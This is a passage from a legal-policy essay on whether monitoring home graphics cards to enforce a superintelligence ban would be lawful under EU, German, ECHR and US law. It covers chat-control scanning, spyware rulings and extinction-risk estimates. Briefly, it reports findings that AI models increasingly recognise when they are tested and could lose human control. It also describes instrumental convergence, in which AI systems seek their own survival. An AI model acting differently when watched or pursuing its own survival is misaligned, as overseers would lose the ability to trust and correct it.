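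The regulation would be most vulnerable on strict necessity. *Landeck* explains that a measure is unnecessary if the state could reasonably achieve the same aim just as effectively by less restrictive means. The gamer would suggest that the EU could instead monitor data centres, cover only the most powerful cards, or require a built-in limit that slowed AI training and reported nothing. The government could answer that owners break such limits, as cryptocurrency miners did with the one Nvidia put on its cards in 2021. That answer would have some force, but the government would need evidence that attestation hardware was harder to defeat.

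She could also ask why the card has to report every day. If a single card needs nearly two years to do anything that requires approval, monthly reports would give the authority plenty of warning. If the necessary computation fell threefold a year for four years, the same card would need about nine days, and weekly reports might become reasonable. The legislature would have to base the interval on figures like these, and daily reports would be difficult to defend under any of them unless the authority was looking for clusters.

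In the final balancing under *Landeck*, the court must consider how serious the interference is, how important the aim is, the owner's connection to the offence and how relevant the data are. Over a year, the IP addresses attached to daily answers could show when the owner was away from home. The government could largely remove this problem by adapting the arrangement in the French piracy case. An intermediary would strip out the IP address, and a different body would keep the list of which card belonged to whom. Nobody could connect the two until a card had sent a "no" answer and an independent body had approved the link.

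With that design, the interference might no longer count as serious, and then the government would not need a threat to national security to justify it. The gamer's best reply would be that most owners have no connection with any offence. The French authority asked for a name only after someone had seen that person's IP address sharing a file, whereas the cards would check people even if nobody had noticed anything suspicious about them.

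Errors would also count in her favour, because daily reports would produce about thirty times as many false alarms as monthly ones. *Ligue des droits humains* would require trained staff to check alarms before anyone suffered consequences. It would also rule out a card that used a self-updating AI model to tell training from gaming, at least without human review of each change. Owners would need to understand the criteria well enough to challenge a "no", although publishing them in detail would help people evade the system.

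As in Strasbourg, the attestation would probably fail the test until home computers became dangerous enough to make it necessary. If they did, and if the government kept the data separate, the CJEU might well uphold less frequent reports from powerful cards. But the court has never approved a permanent check on equipment in people's homes, and the air-travel ruling suggests that it would look for a specific reason to check those machines.

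### Can a permanent ban rely on a temporary exception?

If the judges considered the attestation a serious interference, the government might invoke the exception for threats to national security, which fits well in one respect. In 2020, the CJEU described national security as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures or directly threaten its population. If supporters of a superintelligence ban are right about the danger, a home computer capable of causing it would meet that description more clearly than most terrorist plots.

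The exception's time limit is much harder to meet. A superintelligence ban is meant to be permanent, and the danger would persist because people can't be made to forget an efficient algorithm. The court requires each order to last for a foreseeable period, though a state may renew it if the threat continues. A rule that every card must report for as long as it works looks like the systematic monitoring that the court said it would not accept. Under the Irish murder case, a government would also need concrete circumstances that pointed to a threat, and could not rely on the lasting possibility that somebody might break the ban.

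A legislature could require every new card to contain the attestation function, switched off. A government would activate reporting by an order that lasted, say, six months, and an independent body would examine the evidence before each renewal. This arrangement follows the text of the 2020 judgment, and the function would reveal nothing while switched off.

But the renewals could easily become automatic. Berthélémy and Lund report that national security retention has become permanent in practice in France and Denmark, although they think the CJEU meant it to be exceptional. Rojszczak, in *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data*, stresses that untargeted retention requires a genuine and specific threat, and that judges may examine whether a government was right to rely on the exception. He criticises the position of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court,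 as a distortion. If a government renewed an attestation order for ten years, its case would depend on the CJEU giving more weight to fresh evidence at each renewal than to the total length of the monitoring.

The EU would also have trouble using national security to justify a regulation imposing an EU-wide ban, because national security remains each member state's own responsibility. It could require the dormant hardware as a product standard and leave each member state to order the reporting. But a government that saw no threat might never order it, and offenders could move their cards to that country. Avoiding that gap might require an EU treaty change, which some supporters of stronger controls would want anyway.

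A government would therefore do better to keep the attestation so uninformative that it doesn't need the exception. If the judges in the Belgian case adopt Szpunar's view, technical separation could justify permanent, general retention even of quite revealing data, and a yes-or-no answer would be much easier to defend. If they reject it, the government would have to rely on the narrower ruling about IP addresses, which concerned offences that people commit entirely online and that the state might otherwise be unable to trace. Training a forbidden model at home could be similarly hard to trace, since it may leave no evidence outside the computer.

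### The other measures under the Charter

A record of who buys powerful chips would be the easiest measure to justify. It resembles the identity details that companies may keep about all their customers to help investigate any crime. The authority should not publish it. In *WM and Sovim* (2022), the CJEU struck down a rule that opened registers of companies' real owners to the general public. *The interplay between corporate transparency and personal data protection* (Allioui, 2026) places *Jautiva*, a September 2026 judgment on public access to shareholders' details, in the same line of cases. Publishing the record could also help burglars find people who own powerful graphics cards.

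A detailed workload log sent to an authority would closely resemble the traffic and location data in the last row of the table. A government could not demand it from everyone to enforce the criminal law, unless the judges follow Szpunar and the log's contents can be kept truly separate. The government might be able to demand the log for a short time in response to a serious threat to national security. As under the Convention, it would have to justify requiring a log even if the log stayed sealed inside the computer. A running total of operations, with no times or program names, would be much more likely to pass the test.

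Under *Landeck*, officials who wanted to inspect a particular computer would need reasonable suspicion of the owner, based on objective evidence, and approval from a court or an independent body before they tried to access it. They would also have to notify the owner once that could no longer harm the investigation. General access to the contents of everyone's computers would be unlawful whatever the danger, because under *Schrems* it would destroy the essence of the right to private life, and Article 52(1) does not allow any public interest to outweigh that.

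## What happened when European states tried to put monitoring software on private devices?

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse online that could have put compulsory scanning software on hundreds of millions of private phones and computers. The EU has still not adopted it, and both the member states and the European Parliament rejected compulsory scanning of encrypted messages before any court could consider the plan. German law allows police to secretly install spyware on a suspect's device, within limits that the Federal Constitutional Court has developed since 2008.

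### The plan for detection orders

The Commission argued that abuse material was spreading fast and that the EU could no longer rely on companies to look for it voluntarily, as Pingen (2025) recounts in *CSAM Regulation*. Under its plan, a national authority that found a significant risk of abuse on a messaging or hosting service could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a detection order. The company would have to search its users' content for known abuse images, new ones, or grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. An order could last up to two years for images and one year for grooming. A new EU agency would supply digital fingerprints of known images and pass on the companies' reports to the police.

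The company would have to search the messages of everyone who used the service, or the part of it covered by the order, whether or not anyone suspected them. The plan did not exempt end-to-end encrypted services. The Commission let the companies choose the technology, but Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, describes the draft as including client-side scanning. An encrypted service could hardly have complied in any other way without giving up its encryption.

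Client-side scanning means checking content on the user's own device, before the app encrypts and sends it. The app compares each photograph's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images and reports a match. The fingerprint tolerates small changes, so resizing a picture doesn't prevent a match. This method can only find images that have already been catalogued. To find new images or grooming, the app needs an AI classifier that estimates how likely abuse is, and such classifiers make more mistakes.

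Apple announced a scheme of this kind in August 2021. An iPhone would have checked photographs against a list of image fingerprints before uploading them to Apple's online storage, and Apple could have looked at the matches only once there were about 30. Researchers soon produced unrelated images that shared a fingerprint, and critics warned that governments would demand additions to the list. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

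In 2021, a group of cryptographers and security researchers objected more generally that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device (summarised in anoni.net's *Encryption in the EU Chat Control talks*, 2026). Once the software is in place, someone can make it look for something else by changing its list of fingerprints, and the device's owner cannot tell from the fingerprints what material they represent.

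### The case for detection

Supporters of scanning point to the harm to children. Victims suffer again when images of their abuse circulate for years, and a company's report can lead the police to a child who is still in danger. In March 2026, when the rules that allowed voluntary scanning were about to lapse, Europol's executive director, Catherine de Bolle, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles fingerprints of known images, says that matching images against such fingerprints works and preserves privacy, and that companies already do it. According to anoni.net, the Commission says legal uncertainty keeps some companies from searching on a large scale across the EU.

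Supporters of monitoring also have a human-rights argument. In 1999 someone placed an advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old Finnish boy, and Finnish law gave the police no way to make the internet provider identify the culprit. The European Court of Human Rights held in *K.U. v. Finland* (2008) that Finland had violated the boy's right to private life by failing to protect him. That right can therefore require a state to act, as well as limit what it may do. But the Finnish police wanted to identify one person after a known offence, and the court did not hold that a state must search everyone's messages to discover offences.

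### The Council's lawyers doubt that the plan is legal

The Council Legal Service, which advises the member states' governments when they negotiate EU laws, issued a written opinion on 26 April 2023 (Council of the EU, *Preparation for the trilogue*, 2026). The opinion soon leaked. The lawyers' main concern was that a company under a detection order would have to screen the content of all its users' communications to find a few offenders. They saw a serious risk that the CJEU, following *Schrems*, would find that this compromised the essence of the right to private life, which no aim can justify.

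The lawyers had a second objection in case the judges rejected their argument about the essence of the right. In 2020 the CJEU had allowed automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data only for a limited time and only against a serious threat to national security. The Commission wanted automated analysis of content, which reveals more, for the less weighty purpose of fighting crime. The lawyers suggested limiting the orders to people with at least an indirect link to an abuse offence.

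The Commission's supporters could reply that an order would apply only to a risky service, that an independent body would approve it, and that nobody would see a message unless the software flagged it. American courts accepted a similar argument about drug-sniffing dogs. The reply carries some weight on proportionality, but it does not fully answer the objection about the essence of the right, because the software must examine every message before it can flag any.

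### From compulsory to voluntary scanning

The opinion did not bind the governments, and they went on negotiating for more than two years. Parliament reached its position sooner, in November 2023. It agreed to keep compulsory orders, but only if a judicial authority issued them against particular users or groups, and it excluded end-to-end encrypted messages.

In 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council, tried to revive compulsory detection orders that would also cover encrypted services. Germany and several other states objected, and Denmark gave up in the autumn, Pingen reports. Germany's position mattered because such a law needs the support of governments representing 65% of the EU's population, and Germany alone has almost a fifth. On 26 November 2025 the Council adopted a position without compulsory detection. It would instead make companies assess and reduce the risk of abuse on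 their services, and permanently allow them to scan voluntarily. The Commissioner for Home Affairs, Magnus Brunner, was disappointed and said he preferred Parliament's version, according to Agence Europe's *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament over child sexual abuse*.

The two institutions had therefore moved away from the Commission's plan in opposite directions. Meister (2026) writes in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* that they were arguing over whether companies may voluntarily scan all their users or must scan suspicious ones.

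Voluntary scanning needs special permission because the ePrivacy Directive has protected the confidentiality of messaging and webmail services since December 2020. A temporary exception from 2021 allowed scanning to continue until 3 April 2026. The Commission asked for two more years and the Council agreed, but on 11 March Parliament voted for a much narrower exception. Talks broke down five days later, and on 26 March Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228. The exception lapsed, but Agence Europe's *Four internet giants will continue to voluntarily detect child sexual abuse material* reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced they would carry on scanning.

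The Council revived the proposal by adopting a position on 2 July, although its Presidency had acknowledged in the June note that doing so after Parliament had rejected the proposal would be unprecedented. This sent the text to a second reading, where Parliament can reject or amend it only with an absolute majority of its members, or 361 of 720, more than the 311 votes that had defeated the extension in March. On 9 July Parliament allowed the exception to return but amended the articles on its scope, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026). The Council gave its final approval on 23 July, as the CADE Project reports in *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026). The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 applies until 3 April 2028.

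The final text, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), excludes audio and any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Companies must use the least intrusive technology available, and software that scans text may look only for patterns that suggest abuse. A person must confirm any suspected grooming or previously unknown image before the company reports it. Companies must delete the data within 12 months and publish their error rates every year.

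In one of the recitals, which explain the regulation's reasons, the legislators accepted that even voluntary scanning of messages interferes with the privacy and data protection rights of all users. An EU law that merely permitted companies to check home computers would therefore still need a justification under the Charter. In the United States, the government might avoid the Fourth Amendment by leaving such checks to companies that did them for their own reasons.

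### The talks in December 2026

The negotiators have settled much of the permanent regulation, including most of the rules for the new agency. By June they had also provisionally agreed that the regulation would not oblige anyone to decrypt data or create access to end-to-end encrypted data, according to the Council of the EU. The Presidency proposed a compromise on detection that would let companies keep scanning private messages voluntarily, with more safeguards, and let authorities order searches aimed at specific users. Parliament remained very critical of voluntary scanning, even for known images.

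A sixth round of talks on 29 September produced no agreement on private chats, Rudl reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). According to Alexandersson's *Chat Control 2* (2026), the Presidency later told member states that it had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. A German diplomatic cable from November lists at least nine governments that want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament's negotiators insist that searches should target individual users, require a judge's approval and cover only known material.

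Encryption is also in dispute again. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that Ireland, which now chairs the Council, has proposed dropping the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association fears that companies could then use client-side scanning, although the proposal would not force them to. Nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to Patrick Breyer's *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026). Breyer has long opposed the regulation and also brought the SIM-card case in Strasbourg.

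The negotiators hope to finish on 8 December 2026, but on 2 December they still disagreed on important points. If they fail, the interim regulation will stay in force until 2028.

### What no court has decided

None of these votes settled whether compulsory scanning is lawful. No court has ruled on a detection order, because the EU has never adopted a law that allows one. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, told Rudl that any text allowing mass surveillance would fail in court. Her prediction is consistent with the Legal Service's opinion and with *Podchasov*, where the European Court of Human Rights rejected a duty to weaken encryption. But she could be wrong, because the CJEU has recently become more willing to accept general data retention with technical safeguards.

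The Council's retreat in 2025 is therefore not a legal precedent against monitoring home computers. Governments had political as well as legal reasons to drop compulsory detection, and they could have chosen otherwise if Germany had supported Denmark. The retreat is still discouraging for supporters of a superintelligence ban, because the member states could not agree on compulsory software even to detect child abuse, which almost everyone accepts is a grave and present harm. Many people do not believe the prediction that superintelligence will cause harm.

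### Germany's computer right

In December 2006 the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia authorised its domestic intelligence agency to secretly break into computers. A journalist, a member of the Left party and three lawyers challenged the power in the Federal Constitutional Court, which struck it down on 27 February 2008. The court also recognised a new fundamental right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems.

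Germany's Federal Constitutional Court thought that existing rights left a gap. The secrecy of telecommunications protects messages in transit, but not files stored on a disk. The inviolability of the home does not help someone whose laptop is on a train. The right to control one's personal data deals with particular pieces of information, whereas anyone who breaks into a computer may obtain enough at once to form a picture of the owner's personality. The new right the court recognised covers personal computers, phones and other systems that can hold a wide range of personal data, but not something like a heating controller with no network connection.

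Confidentiality protects the data in the computer, and integrity protects the machine itself. The court treated the state as interfering with a computer's integrity once it could use the machine's functions or stored data, even if it had not yet read anything. By then the state had overcome the main technical obstacle to spying on the owner or manipulating her files.

Secret access is lawful only if facts point to a concrete danger to an exceptionally important interest. The court named life, physical safety, liberty, and public interests so important that a threat to them endangers the state or the foundations of human existence. An uncontrolled superintelligence would plainly qualify if supporters of a ban are right about it. But officials would also need facts connecting particular people to the danger, although they would not have to show that it was imminent. A judge must normally approve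 access beforehand, and the law must protect the most intimate part of private life.

In 2016 the court accepted in principle that the federal police could search computers secretly to prevent terrorism, but it required an independent body to screen the results for intimate material before the police used them. In 2021 it held that the state must also help protect computers from attacks by others. An authority that discovers an unknown security flaw must weigh the benefit to investigators of keeping it secret against the risk to everyone else. A compulsory attestation system with a serious flaw would raise the same problem on a larger scale.

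### The 2025 decisions on state spyware

In two decisions of 24 June 2025, known as *Trojaner I* and *Trojaner II*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered complaints organised by the campaign group Digitalcourage against police spyware. One kind of spyware captures messages on a device before the app encrypts them or after it decrypts them. Another, called an online search, can read everything on the device.

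The most important change concerned spyware that captures only messages. In 2008 the court said that if such software was technically limited to current communications, only the right to secrecy of telecommunications applied. In 2025 it held that the computer right applies as well, however little the software collects, because the police still have to break into the device.

The judges upheld North Rhine-Westphalia's power to use this spyware to prevent terrorist offences. But they struck down the federal power to use it to investigate offences with a maximum sentence of three years or less, because such offences are not serious enough. Breaches of a superintelligence ban with a 20-year maximum would easily pass that test.

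The court found the online search provision unconstitutional on a formal ground. The German constitution requires a statute that restricts certain rights to name them, and parliament had not named the secrecy of telecommunications. The court left the provision in force until parliament replaced it. Parliament can easily correct such a mistake, but a hastily drafted monitoring law could fail for the same reason.

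### Would a court treat attestation differently?

A narrow attestation differs from both message scanning and police spyware, but it shares one important feature with scanning:

| | Compulsory message scanning | Secret police spyware | Narrow attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software examines | Everyone's messages and images | Messages, or everything on the device | A count of AI operations |
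| Whose devices | All users of a service | People linked to a serious danger or crime | All owners of a covered chip |
| What the owner knows | That scanning happens, but not what is on the list | Usually nothing until afterwards | What the chip reports and when |
| What leaves the device | Suspected matches | Whatever the spyware collects | "Yes" or "no" |

A chip that only counts operations does not examine messages or files, so the Legal Service's argument about the essence of privacy would not apply to it. Counting operations is also more reliable than interpreting a conversation. But a chip that had to distinguish forbidden training from a game or a lawful AI project would need something like the classifiers used to detect grooming, and it would make similar errors.

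The German government would have a stronger legal case if it monitored openly. The court set a high threshold for spyware partly because people cannot challenge surveillance they do not know about. The owner of an attesting graphics card could read the statute and go to court before the card sent anything, so the judges would probably not require evidence of a concrete danger involving her. But the German Bar Association still objects to voluntary scanning under the interim regulation, even though companies must tell users about it, because the scanning is not based on suspicion of anyone in particular.

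After the 2025 decisions, it is a weaker defence to say that an attestation reports very little. If the state forced new code onto an existing computer, a German court would probably find an interference with the computer's integrity, however little the code reported. A function built into a new chip would be easier to defend if it could not read files and nobody could extend it later, because the state would not have gained the kind of access that worried the judges in 2008. But a fixed function would be difficult to reconcile with a ban whose limits have to fall as algorithms improve. One solution would be to let an independent body change the number of permitted operations, while the hardware prevented anyone from changing what the chip measured or sent.

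The closest German precedent for checking everyone is a case about number plates. Bavarian police used cameras to read passing plates, compared them with a list of wanted vehicles and immediately deleted those that did not match. The Federal Constitutional Court had said in March 2008 that such a check did not interfere with the rights of drivers whose plates did not match. It reversed that view in December 2018, reasoning that people should be able to travel without having to account to the state for their honesty. A computer that regularly sends "yes" would also make its owner account to the state in this way.

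The court said that number-plate checks generally need a specific reason, but that the state may sometimes check people without one if they are doing something risky or control a particular source of danger. A government could argue that a rack of powerful chips is such a source, once it had evidence that someone could use the rack for dangerous training, but the argument would be weak for a single gaming computer today.

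The other measures fit more easily into the German case law. Recording who buys a chip does not require access to a computer, so only the buyer's right to control her data would apply. Sending a detailed workload log to an authority would interfere with the confidentiality of the machine, and requiring this of everyone would be very hard to justify. Secret inspection over a network is an online search, which the state may carry out only against particular people and under the strict conditions for spyware.

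These rules apply mainly to German legislation. If the EU required attestation through a regulation that left member states no choice, the German court would normally apply the Charter instead of the German constitution. The CJEU has not recognised a separate right to the integrity of a computer, so an owner would have to argue that the rights to private life and personal data protect the machine.

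## How far does the scale of the danger change the legal answer?

Supporters of a superintelligence ban have a powerful answer to most objections that computer owners could raise in court. Judges weigh an intrusion against the harm it would prevent, and here the harm is the death of everyone. Compared with that, requiring a graphics card to report one fact about itself hardly matters, and even inspecting every home might be justified.

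The argument holds even if extinction is unlikely. About eight billion people are alive today, so a measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They point out that governments already take strict precautions against nuclear accidents and other risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

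Extinction is also irreversible. If a court wrongly upholds a monitoring law, a later court can correct the mistake, but if it wrongly strikes one down, nobody may survive to correct it. Judge Robert Warren reasoned this way in *United States v. Progressive*, when he blocked the magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. He wrote that a mistake against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, while a mistake against the government could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He blocked the article even though he accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide.

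In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Chief Justice Fred Vinson's opinion, joined by three other justices, asked whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified the restriction on speech. The Court later retreated from this test, and since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) the government can punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

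The extinction argument would justify almost anything. If preventing extinction outweighs every right, the state may read everyone's files and detain AI researchers who have committed no crime. Somebody worried about engineered viruses could demand the same powers over biologists. A grave threat is therefore not enough for courts, which also want evidence that the danger is real, reasons to think the particular measure would reduce it, and limits on how long the measure lasts.

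### What experts believe about the risk

Expert estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from effectively zero, given by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists others, including 20% from Yoshua Bengio and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. These figures are hard to compare because many experts give no time frame, and some mean extinction while others include a permanent loss of human power.

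The largest survey, from 2023, covered 2,778 AI researchers, and one question asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). Users of the forecasting site Metaculus are less worried. In March 2026 they put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about three percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated).

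A lawyer for a computer owner would ask who had answered these surveys. When researchers put the 2023 question to the audience at a public event at Harvard, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, probably in large part because worried people had chosen to attend. A government lawyer could reply with Field's survey of 111 AI experts, which found that those least worried about catastrophe were the least familiar with the arguments that it could happen. Nearly two-thirds had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. But only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers who did came from one fellowship programme.

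Field's survey could also help both sides. Of the experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth of them must have agreed with both statements.

A court would probably give more weight to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote with advice from nominees of over 30 countries. They described loss of control over AI as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity, but gave no numerical estimate, and reported that experts disagree about whether human extinction is plausible. They judged that AI systems could not yet escape human control, and that there was too little evidence to show whether current abilities would grow into that danger. But they also reported that the length of the tasks AI agents could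 complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that models increasingly recognised when they were being tested. Their evidence stops in December 2025, so a court would also need newer evidence.

These sources concern AI in general, and most of the risk they describe comes from companies with huge data centres. To defend home monitoring in court, a government would need evidence about what somebody could build with a few graphics cards while a ban was in force elsewhere, and none of these sources directly provides it.

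### Who bears the burden of uncertainty?

Governments would rely on *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) to argue that judges should leave disputed science to legislators. In February 1902, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to be vaccinated because smallpox was spreading. Henning Jacobson refused, and a court fined him $5. He wanted to present evidence that vaccination was dangerous and ineffective. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote for a seven-justice majority that a community may defend itself against an epidemic and that the legislature may choose between opposing medical theories. He said courts should intervene only if a law has no "real or substantial relation" to public safety or plainly invades a constitutional right.

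By this reasoning, Congress could choose to believe Hinton and not LeCun. But Jacobson did not dispute that smallpox was in Cambridge and increasing, and doctors had used the vaccine for about a century. Nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, and no country has tried compulsory attestation to prevent one. Jacobson could also pay the fine and remain unvaccinated, whereas an owner who refused monitoring might have to give up her computer.

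The Supreme Court cited *Jacobson* in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), when it let Virginia sterilise a young woman whom officials had labelled feeble-minded. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover the operation.

When a law restricts a specific constitutional right, modern courts often count uncertain evidence against the government. California banned the sale of violent video games to children and supported the ban with psychological studies. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), holding that ambiguous proof was not enough. The Fourth Amendment standard is less strict, but *Chandler*, the case about drug tests for politicians, still requires the danger to be "substantial and real".

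An American judge would therefore probably accept Congress's view that superintelligence is dangerous, since serious researchers share it, but would look much more closely at Congress's view that homes need monitoring. On that second point, a few good tests could matter more than a survey of thousands of experts. If government scientists trained a model on ordinary gaming hardware and showed that it could do dangerous work, judges would have concrete evidence to assess.

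EU law also allows legislators to act before scientists agree. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's lower court upheld the Council's ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. The Council feared that the antibiotic's use in feed would make human infections harder to treat, although the EU's own scientific committee had seen no immediate risk. The court said that the institutions could act before proving the danger, but could not rely on a purely hypothetical one, and had to explain why they disagreed with the committee. A regulation on home computers would need a similar scientific record.

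*Korematsu v. United States* (1944) shows what can happen when judges accept a claimed emergency without examining the evidence. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the army removed about 110,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. A court convicted Fred Korematsu for staying in his home town in California. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction six to three, deferring to the army's judgment that it could not quickly separate the disloyal from the loyal.

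The general in charge had reported that people on the coast were signalling to enemy ships. The FBI and the federal agency that monitored radio traffic had found no evidence of this. Justice Department lawyers knew that, but the government did not plainly tell the Court. A federal judge overturned Korematsu's conviction in 1983 after researchers found the documents. In 2018 Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the 1944 decision had been "gravely wrong the day it was decided".

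Compulsory attestation is a far smaller wrong than mass removal, and it would not single out an ethnic group. But a government might well base its case for monitoring on secret tests, or on tests by companies that do not want to publish their methods. *Korematsu* is a good reason for judges to insist that independent experts see the results, in a closed hearing if necessary.

### Would monitoring prevent the catastrophe?

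A government also has to connect its measure to the danger. In *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), a case about police roadblocks set up to find drugs, the US Supreme Court accepted that the drug trade caused enormous harm, but held that "the gravity of the threat alone cannot be dispositive" of how police may fight it. The Court also considered how closely the roadblocks were connected to the danger, and would not let police stop drivers merely because any of them might turn out to be a criminal.

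The Court's exception for roadblocks against an imminent terrorist attack would help a government only in a specific emergency. If officials learned that somebody in a certain town was about to complete a dangerous training run, a court might similarly let them check powerful computers there. They could also enter a house without a warrant if they had good reason to believe the run was inside and waiting would be disastrous. Neither power would let them check every computer in the country indefinitely.

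People who cite the risk of extinction to justify home monitoring often leave out how likely the monitoring is to prevent it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity if someone built it. The benefit of monitoring also depends on the chance that the builder would use home hardware, and on the chance that monitoring would stop a project that other controls had missed. If those chances were 1% and 10%, monitoring would reduce the risk of extinction by one in 10,000. Supporters could fairly reply that this would still save 800,000 lives on average. But the true figure could be far higher or lower, and a court would want evidence for each of these guesses.

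Monitoring could create its own dangers. Scher and colleagues concede that even their agreement, which does not extend to homes, would open some paths to authoritarian rule, although they think the present course is riskier. Monitoring every home would make that concern more serious.

### An illustration: 100 million computers

Suppose again that 100 million home computers must report and 100 owners are breaking the ban, but the system now wrongly flags 0.1% of compliant machines, ten times the rate in the earlier example. All these numbers are invented.

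| | Number of owners | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the ban | 100 | At most 100 |
| Obeying the ban | 99,999,900 | About 100,000 |

Even if the system catches every offender, only about one flagged owner in 1,000 is guilty. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in a million for the system to flag no more innocent owners than guilty ones. Repeating the test would help only if the errors were random, because a faulty chip would probably fail again.

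Courts have accepted low success rates for minor intrusions. In his *Edmond* dissent, Chief Justice William Rehnquist noted that a lawful sobriety checkpoint had caught 1.6% of the drivers it stopped, and that a lawful immigration checkpoint had found illegal immigrants in 0.12% of vehicles, or about one in 1,000. The immigration officers had only asked brief questions. An agency could therefore argue that a flag justifies a letter or a short technical test, but it would not justify searching a home.

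### What if the worst offenders evade the system?

The people most determined to break the ban would try hardest to avoid detection. They could keep old graphics cards offline or tamper with new ones. If 90 of the 100 offenders escaped detection, the system would catch at most ten while flagging about 100,000 innocent owners. An owner could then argue that monitoring is unnecessary because it burdens innocent owners while missing most of the people it is supposed to stop. The extinction argument strengthens her point, because if one success would kill everyone, catching most offenders may not be enough.

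The government could answer that stopping some offenders still reduces the risk. The size of the reduction depends on how likely each offender is to succeed. The next table shows the chance that at least one offender causes a catastrophe if they all work independently.

| Each offender's chance of success | 100 remain active | 50 remain active | 10 remain active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
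| 1% | 63% | 39% | 9.6% |
| 10% | Almost 100% | 99.5% | 65% |

Catching half of the offenders roughly halves the danger if each is unlikely to succeed, but achieves almost nothing if each has a good chance of success. The table probably overstates the benefit of monitoring, since the offenders who escape are likely to be the most skilled.

The table leaves out deterrence. Some people would never start if they expected their computers to report them, and others would have to use slow, old equipment, which would give the authorities more time to receive a tip. The Second Circuit accepted similar reasoning about subway bag searches, and the CJEU does not require a measure to catch everyone. But the government would still have to show that less intrusive controls would not deter people as well.

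### Derogation under the European Convention

Article 15 of the Convention lets a state derogate from some of its duties, including those under Article 8, during a war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". It must tell the Secretary General of the Council of Europe what it has done and why. Its measures may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and the European Court of Human Rights can review them.

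Extinction would threaten the life of a nation. The emergency must also be actual or imminent, but the court interprets this generously and does not require a government to wait for disaster to strike. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain derogated so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the court accepted that Britain faced an emergency, although al-Qaeda had not yet attacked it and no other Convention state had derogated. Britain still lost, because the law let it detain only foreigners even though some British citizens posed the same threat.

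A government could rely on the judgment to act before anyone had built a superintelligence. It would still need evidence that the danger from home computers was imminent and that monitoring them was strictly required. A derogation would not suspend the EU Charter, under which the CJEU allows general data retention for national security only for limited periods.

### The duty to protect life

Article 2 of the Convention requires states to protect people's lives. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and buried nearby homes, killing 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the Grand Chamber held that Turkey had violated Article 2 because officials knew or should have known of a real and immediate risk and did too little about it.

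The court went further in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), brought by an association of older Swiss women. It held by 16 votes to one that Switzerland had violated Article 8 by failing to put adequate climate rules in place. States must therefore act against some dangers that build up over decades and come from many sources. Supporters of a ban could argue that states must also act against dangerous AI.

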